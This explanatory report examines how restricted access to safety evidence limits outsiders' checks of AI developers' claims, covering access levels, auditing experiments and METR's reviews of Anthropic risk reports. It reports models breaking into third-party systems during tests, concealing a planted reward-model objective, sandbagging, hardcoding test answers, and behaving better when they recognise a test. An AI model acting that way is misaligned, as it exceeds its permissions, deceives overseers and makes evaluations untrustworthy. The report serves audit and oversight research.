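# Restricted access to safety evidence and outsiders' ability to check AI safety claims

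## What safety evidence is, who holds it and what checking a claim requires

Safety evidence is the material behind a developer's safety claims, which are its statements about the dangers of its AI models. This evidence consists of test results, training records, logs, internal documents and the knowledge of staff. A developer may claim, for instance, that its model will not help a novice build a weapon, or that the risk of the model sabotaging the company's own work is very low. Developers make these claims in system cards, which they issue alongside new models, and in risk reports, where they argue how large a given risk from their models is.

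Developers' safety claims are public, but most of the evidence stays inside the companies, and governments and testing contractors hold some of the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Customers, insurers, investors and lawmakers still rely on the claims, even though the developer making a claim usually has a commercial interest in people believing it.

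### One claim and the evidence behind it

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had given a lower risk rating in its report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, where it called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave the same explanation in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and referred to increased uncertainty.

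Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument that risk is "low" into eight claims, several with sub-claims, and a sceptic could ask for different evidence on each. The table pairs some of these claims with the records that would settle them, or at least reduce the uncertainty.

| Anthropic's claim | What a sceptic would ask to see | Where that evidence sits |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed) | Full transcripts of the tests, and attempts to draw out hidden abilities by further training | The model itself; internal test records |
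| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Every recorded incident, with its frequency and severity | Company logs; contractors' and governments' test logs |
| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, present across all situations, is very unlikely | Training data and methods, results from earlier models, readings of the model's internals during tests | Training records; the model's weights |
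| Safeguards are likely to stop harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations | How often the monitoring of internal use misses a bad action | Monitoring logs; security staff |
| The company has considered enough kinds of threat | The scenarios that staff raised and dismissed | Internal documents; interviews |

The low risk rating depends heavily on the third row. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has pervasive, undetected misalignment, so the low rating relies on the judgment that such misalignment is very unlikely. That judgment is based partly on the company's experience with earlier models and its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, very little of which outsiders can see.

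The incidents behind the new rating show how much can depend on internal logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into third parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August only because they were assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Outsiders could not have discovered the fourth case by questioning Claude.

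The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a second failure of this kind, described deep in the August report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. A tester using the public product would have found the filters working throughout that period.

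A single company does not always hold all the relevant records. An outside partner built the tests in which the four break-ins occurred and misconfigured them so that the models could reach the open internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

### Kinds of access

What outsiders can establish depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted the usual terms for types of access from software testing to AI. Black-box access allows outsiders only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the network computes as it handles an input) and the gradients (which show how a small change to a weight or an input would alter the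 result). It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and, in a fuller version, the staff.

Black-box testers can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Access to gradients lets testers search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model does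 not normally show. But even full white-box access does not reveal how a developer chose its training data or the unpublished results of its own tests.

A tester who sees only a model's outputs would miss cases where the model recognises a test but does not say so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of its automated audit transcripts it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to know how much to discount the other results.

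*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system in question, works whatever the system's design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than reading source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Black-box tests do show how a system would behave in practice when the auditor queries the same version that customers use and the model behaves the same whether or not it detects a test. Both conditions have become harder to take for granted, and researchers have since run experiments to measure how much more auditors find with deeper access.

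The access researchers say they need depends on what they are studying. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety studies and interviewed AI researchers. They sorted access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background information such as training data. Sampling was enough for much of the work that measures what a model does, but not for explaining why the model does it. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models.

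### Structured access

Fully releasing a model would give outsiders, including criminals, nearly everything on the white-box list. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed a middle course of the same name, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets others use it under conditions. The early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface, forbidding some uses and requiring review of others. The developer needs to control how people use the model and to stop them from copying or altering it to escape those controls.

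Shevlane's reasoning depends on the fact that a model, like other software, is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. It can also revoke that access later, which it can't do once it has released the file.

The idea began as a way to deploy products safely, but applies equally to checking claims. An outside researcher could write a program that analyses a model's internals, send it to the developer, and receive only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a strong version, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its parameters. Bucknall and Trager recommended dedicated research interfaces with fine-tuning, word probabilities, more background information, and continued access to old model versions so that others can reproduce results.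 They did not include direct inspection of weights, because weights are very sensitive and the methods for interpreting them were immature.

An obvious weakness of structured access is that the developer decides who gets it. Shevlane concedes that, on its own, structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require a minimum of access for outside researchers. The problem matters more for checking claims than for selling a product, because without such rules the company whose claim is in doubt would choose who checks it and under what conditions.

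### Repeating a test, verifying evidence, assessing independently

People use "external review" for activities that differ a good deal in what they can establish. The least demanding is repeating a test, which requires the questions, the scoring rule and the same model. Access to the model is often the obstacle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two products built on one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply through verification programmes to use Mythos. A member of the public who repeats a hacking test on Fable is testing the model and its safeguards together, and cannot tell which of them produced a refusal. The August report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic does not plan to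 release it, so the public cannot repeat the test on it at all. Even a perfect repetition confirms only that the reported number is right, not that the test measures the danger.

Verifying stated evidence means checking whether the evidence a company has written down is sound and supports its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A careful reader of such a document can catch a weak inference or a missing scenario, but cannot examine evidence that the company's staff left out or never noticed, such as a log that nobody searched.

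Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming the company's preferred ones, and to have access to training processes, governance records and staff as well as models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with best practice in early 2026, auditors still take much of what the company provides on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For technical and organisational reasons, the two upper levels were not yet feasible when they wrote, even with a willing company.

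### Why companies and governments withhold evidence

The risk of misuse is the strongest argument for restricting access to safety evidence. Evidence that a model can help make a pathogen includes some of that help. A detailed account of how a safeguard works also shows readers how to defeat it, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason. Partial disclosure does not always solve the problem. Shevlane observes that with practical know-how, there may be no point at which a reader knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the final piece of code that produces text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not get it to work or found substitute code online and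 had the complete chatbot.

Disclosing trade secrets raises a similar problem but harms different people. Bucknall and Trager point out that a model's size alone can give competitors a target, that rivals can train a cheaper imitation on a model's outputs, and that someone with full access to the activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. Each new account for an outside tester also gives thieves another way in. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, examined these dangers in a paper on third-party access to closed models. If a thief obtains the weights, the company loses its investment and the public loses the safeguards, so a company can have both commercial and safety reasons for restricting access, which outsiders find hard to tell apart. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe the architecture and training of GPT-4 in 2023.

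Customer privacy also limits access to records of how people use a model. These logs may be the best evidence of real harm, but they contain medical worries, legal trouble and company secrets that users never agreed to show an auditor. National security is another reason for secrecy. A government tester may have to compare a model's answer about a weapon with classified facts to judge whether it is correct, and the comparison then becomes classified too. If the tester publicly stated that a model fails at a particular step, an adversary would learn which step is hard.

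The most obvious reason is cost, because outside testing uses computing power and the time of the same engineers who fix safety problems. Brundage and colleagues expect the expense to rise with the level of assurance. They also warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the conscientious ones will carry a burden that their rivals avoid.

These reasons all apply to particular items of evidence, not to a claim as a whole. A toxin recipe should be kept secret, but it is much harder to justify withholding how many months a filter was switched off.

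The barriers take several forms. Redaction removes passages before publication, though readers can see that something is missing if the company marks the cuts. A redaction is material if it hides something that a conclusion depends on. Contracts can limit what an evaluator may examine and publish, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant deeper access under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some records are internal-only, and outsiders may not know that they exist. Under limited release, employees use a model daily while most researchers have no access to it. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay addressed to the AI safety community, calls this a "model access gap". Export controls, which are government limits on who may receive a technology, can block foreign evaluators from using a model at all. Fees and membership rules shut out people who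 cannot pay for a technical standard or join the group that circulates a finding.

### What a reader may infer from withheld evidence

Economists have a standard argument that sellers' silence about the quality of their goods suggests the quality is low. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and people now call it unravelling. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. If they all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent, so a buyer who understands the argument treats silence as an admission of low quality.

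The argument holds only if sellers can prove what they say, buyers know that sellers have the information, and disclosure costs nothing. It weakens as disclosure becomes more costly. If proof costs the seller 10 points, sellers above 20 still disclose and the silent ones average 10. At a cost of 30, only sellers above 60 disclose, and the silent average rises to 30. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses, and buyers learn nothing from silence. The reasons for secrecy in AI have the same effect. When a developer has a credible reason to withhold evidence, a reader should think less badly of its silence, to a degree that depends on how much harm disclosure would really do.

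The harm from disclosure also depends on who sees the evidence. Publishing the details of a biological weapons test could be reckless, but showing them to one vetted specialist, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement, is far less risky. A developer's decision to keep such a result from the public is therefore almost no evidence of whether the result was good. If the developer also refuses the specialist, even though the specialist would pay for the review, most of the innocent explanations no longer apply and the unravelling argument regains much of its force.

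Readers also have to know that there was something to disclose. A blacked-out paragraph shows them that something was withheld. But when a system card omits the effect of evaluation awareness, they can't tell whether the company measured it and withheld the result or never measured it. Disclosing failures can also make a company look worse to a careless reader than one that discloses none. The missed transcripts and the idle filters, for example, are public because Anthropic published them.

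When the public cannot see the evidence, it often gets an evaluator's verdict instead. To illustrate how much an endorsement should change a reader's belief, suppose the reader starts at 50% belief in a safety claim, and the evaluator endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the evaluator would endorse 90 true claims and 20 false ones. Since 90 of the 110 endorsed claims are true, the reader's belief should rise to about 82%.

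Suppose the company now limits what the evaluator sees, and the share of false claims the evaluator endorses rises from 20% to 50%. The evaluator is as honest and skilled as before, and the endorsement may use the same words, but it is now right in only 90 cases out of 140, so belief in the claim reaches only about 64%. A refusal to endorse is also weaker evidence, cutting belief to 17% instead of 11%.

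Control over publication can do similar damage even when evaluators have good access. Suppose the company hires two such evaluators, who err independently, and publishes one favourable verdict if it gets any. A true claim then gets a published endorsement 99% of the time and a false one 36% of the time. An endorsed claim is therefore about 73% likely to be true, and the reader has no sign that there was a second evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

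A reader needs to know the terms of the review to make any of these adjustments. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors must disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret their results. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review by disclosing which document they had worked from, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and that it had required no redactions.

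## How much more auditors find with deeper access

The argument that outsiders need more than black-box access goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues matched common testing methods to the access each one requires. With queries alone, auditors can run test sets, write attacks by hand and use search algorithms that work from the model's replies. If auditors also see the probability of each word, they can guide the search by how close the model came to a harmful answer. Fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks and studies of activations need white-box access or its equivalent.

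Casper and colleagues drew their evidence from published research, most of which used models that anyone could download and inspect. This evidence shows that deeper access gives auditors more methods, but not how much more they find, since auditors have limited time and can waste it on a poor tool. To measure that, experimenters need a model whose flaw they know and auditors who don't know what it is. Several groups have since run such experiments.

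### An audit game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid an objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

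The four teams knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three found the objective, using methods that included attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the team that failed could only query the model through an API (an online interface for programs), while a team that succeeded had the weights and training data.

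This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to settle it. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. The data contained the documents that had taught the model about reward models, so a thorough search could reveal the objective without any examination of the model's activations. The game therefore supports outside-the-box access at least as strongly as white-box access.

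Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that researchers can't repeat such an auditing game with the same people, who now know the answer. They also cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Thousands of automated audits

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and ran more than 11,000 audits. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each version not to confess, which produced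 56 models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat. Its three best tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts. Depending on the tool, the target model then continued raw text (58.0% success), wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), or continued a reply whose opening words the helper had chosen (51.6%). Without the helper, these methods did no better than chat.

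Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. They lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

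One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With the weaker training against confession, this worked in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

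The white-box tools sometimes found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence, and the best agents of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5.

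AuditBench also covers only part of what Casper and colleagues meant by white-box access. The agent could not fine-tune the models, use their gradients to search for failures or read their training data. Its black-box tools let it remove the chat format and choose the first words of a reply, which ordinary users of a chat product can't do. A developer could grant that kind of access without exposing any of a model's internals, and in this benchmark it helped the agent more than access to the activations did.

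Even so, the best tools helped little on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Average success on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

These experiments rely on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely. If so, auditors using white-box tools could find less in a commercial model than these experiments suggest.

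Crude training of a model organism can also have the opposite effect, making a white-box tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from an existing collection, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their step-by-step reasoning scored 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. They then retrained the models with a method that contrasts preferred and rejected answers, which repaired much of the damage. The models that recovered most in knowledge and chat quality also tended to become easier to audit with a "logit lens", a tool that translates activations partway through the network into words.

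Wang and colleagues also built models with planted biases in medical reasoning. One group was biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and another towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, with and without white-box tools for examining their internals. All three tools helped it identify the racial bias, but one, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

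Black-box auditing worked best on the models that mentioned the bias in their chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79). This is a problem for outsiders, because developers often hide the chain of thought from ordinary users.

More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Models with the racial bias showed more of it in their activations if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed less of it if they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and they provide no simple way to adjust results from planted flaws to predict how well an audit would detect natural ones.

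### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors access, so it would help to know whether other resources can make up for the lack of it. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audits. They varied each probe's size, number of queries and access to the model, and ran each combination 64 times. Access increased in steps, from the model's output alone, to the numerical scores behind it, to the activations of more and more layers.

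One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and with larger probes, adding queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has little need for the internals.

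Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. In this task, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a probe would assign a higher suspicion score to a random manipulated response than to a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's predictions got about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the scores behind the predictions raised this result by 0.08 on average, access to the last hidden layer by 0.06 and access to the first hidden layer by 0.05, while access to the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it retains more information about the input, which makes a swap easier to detect.

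The simulated developer supplied the real activations for the substituted input. A more determined developer might forge activations to match the auditor's query, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking activations across many layers is harder than changing an answer.

The third task was closer to current safety audits. It used probes to detect when four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, lied about whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

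| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. But each further layer added 0.01 or less, so one possible compromise is for a company to give auditors the activations of a single layer and withhold the rest. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

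Deeper access seems to help less with unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. More access and more data sometimes made these results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. A safety auditor rarely knows in advance what form a model's deception would take, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what an audit would achieve.

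Goyal and colleagues tested only methods that read a model's outputs and activations, so they did not measure how much auditors gain from fine-tuning a model or inspecting its training data. Other methods might also find more with the same access.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, running more queries reduces random error but doesn't correct the resulting bias. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that models recognise tests and that this materially affects every black-box result. Apollo, which tests leading developers' models for deception before release, wrote the piece with AVERI, the auditing organisation where Miles Brundage works.

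Apollo's best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the chain of thought of the model o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment shows that the suspicion itself changed o3's behaviour, but only people with permission to edit the model's reasoning can run it.

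Reading the chain of thought does not always reveal when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found written signs of this recognition in 0.8% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, and signs in the model's activations in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with recognising tests, both this model and Claude Opus 4.6 showed more of some kinds of misbehaviour.

Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to the full chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any access the company's own staff relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else would work as well. This rule would keep up with new techniques better than a fixed list of access types, but it would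 give outsiders little at a company whose own testing was shallow.

Apollo has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but the o3 result still shows that a black-box test can substantially understate bad behaviour. It doesn't show the size of this effect in other models, which deeper access would help evaluators measure. However, steering a model's activations can introduce new errors. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate was 22.3%, well below its rate with ordinary chat.

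Auditors with white-box access to a finished model would still miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees.

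### Grading access and grading assurance

"External testing" can mean anything from a few days of queries to months inside a company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes standard levels of access for evaluators, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
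|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; chain of thought; versions from earlier in training or without safety training; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; how safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Detailed methods behind the company's tests; settings used in deployment | At least 20 working days | Large gains in capability |
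| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Some evaluators have had less access than even AL1 requires. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 had access for less than a week. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

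They also doubt that auditors can substitute one kind of access for another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which evaluators would struggle to find through queries even if they had all the training data. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can substitute one resource for another, but mainly in the fairness task, where the outputs already contained the answer. A backdoor doesn't show in the outputs until someone happens to use the trigger, so auditors have much less scope for substitution.

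The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, though AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, which relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
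- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit can rank high on access but low on assurance. Evaluators with AL3 access might examine a model's activations for five weeks but trust the company that customers will get the same model. Their findings could be excellent, but the public would still have only the company's word that they applied to the model customers use. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of one version of a model would then not count indefinitely as evidence about its successors.

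### Access without settled methods

By September 2026, leading companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to ensure the results would be useful. The experiments with planted flaws support the distinction in its title, since AuditBench's agent often had the relevant evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion.

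Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

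Auditors who use a repeatable method and find nothing could at least report how often that method, with the same access, has found flaws that researchers planted. The figure would be imperfect, given the doubts about planted flaws, but without it readers can only guess how much the result should change their minds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the method detects 58% of such flaws, as the best tool in AuditBench did, the reader's estimate should fall to about 30%. If it detects 22%, the average on the hardest models, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

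Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised tests with results that people can interpret. He set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. Anyone with access to a model could repeat public tests, but developers could also train for them, which is the problem Cotra describes. Auditors could publish their methods and keep the questions secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors about the questions.

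Outsiders with little access still have some advantages. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that users and independent researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. It discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica, working from outside the company, reported that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, because its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. Access to the model's internals would not have settled which standard of fairness to apply.

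## Redacted risk reports and outside reviews, 2025 to August 2026

Outsiders can also check a developer's written argument without testing the model. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews of five such arguments by Anthropic, each time after reading material the public had not seen. Comparing what METR read with what Anthropic published gives some idea of how far a reader can rely on a redacted report.

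### The October 2025 pilot

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic cut some passages from the public version, either because they would increase the risk of misuse or because they were commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. It let METR read everything it had cut and asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

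METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR reviewed the report. A small METR team received a draft on 20 August and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave the team a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

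METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment relied on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that quietly reduced an ability relevant to its danger thresholds. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, since a model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

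In one of those answers, Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question made the report more accurate, but METR depended on Anthropic to investigate.

METR tried to check the answers independently by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", the computing power a model's performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. Those estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump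 in ability between earlier models and Opus 4.

METR acknowledged at the time that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A dishonest company could have given false answers to the checklist, with only one interview to check them against, or left damaging results out of the documents it shared. METR also distinguished its review, which looked for faults in Anthropic's case, from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case.

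An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and METR agreed with the overall conclusion. METR thought the redactions were justified. The only material ones, in its view, covered the compute estimates and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Readers still couldn't see the information, but they now knew that the argument relied on it and that an outside reviewer had seen it.

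### Four tests for a redaction

METR applied the same criteria when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists four:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
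- Materiality: whether the hidden text bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Taken literally, the materiality test would miss a redacted passage that persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic. METR addressed this separately by stating that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

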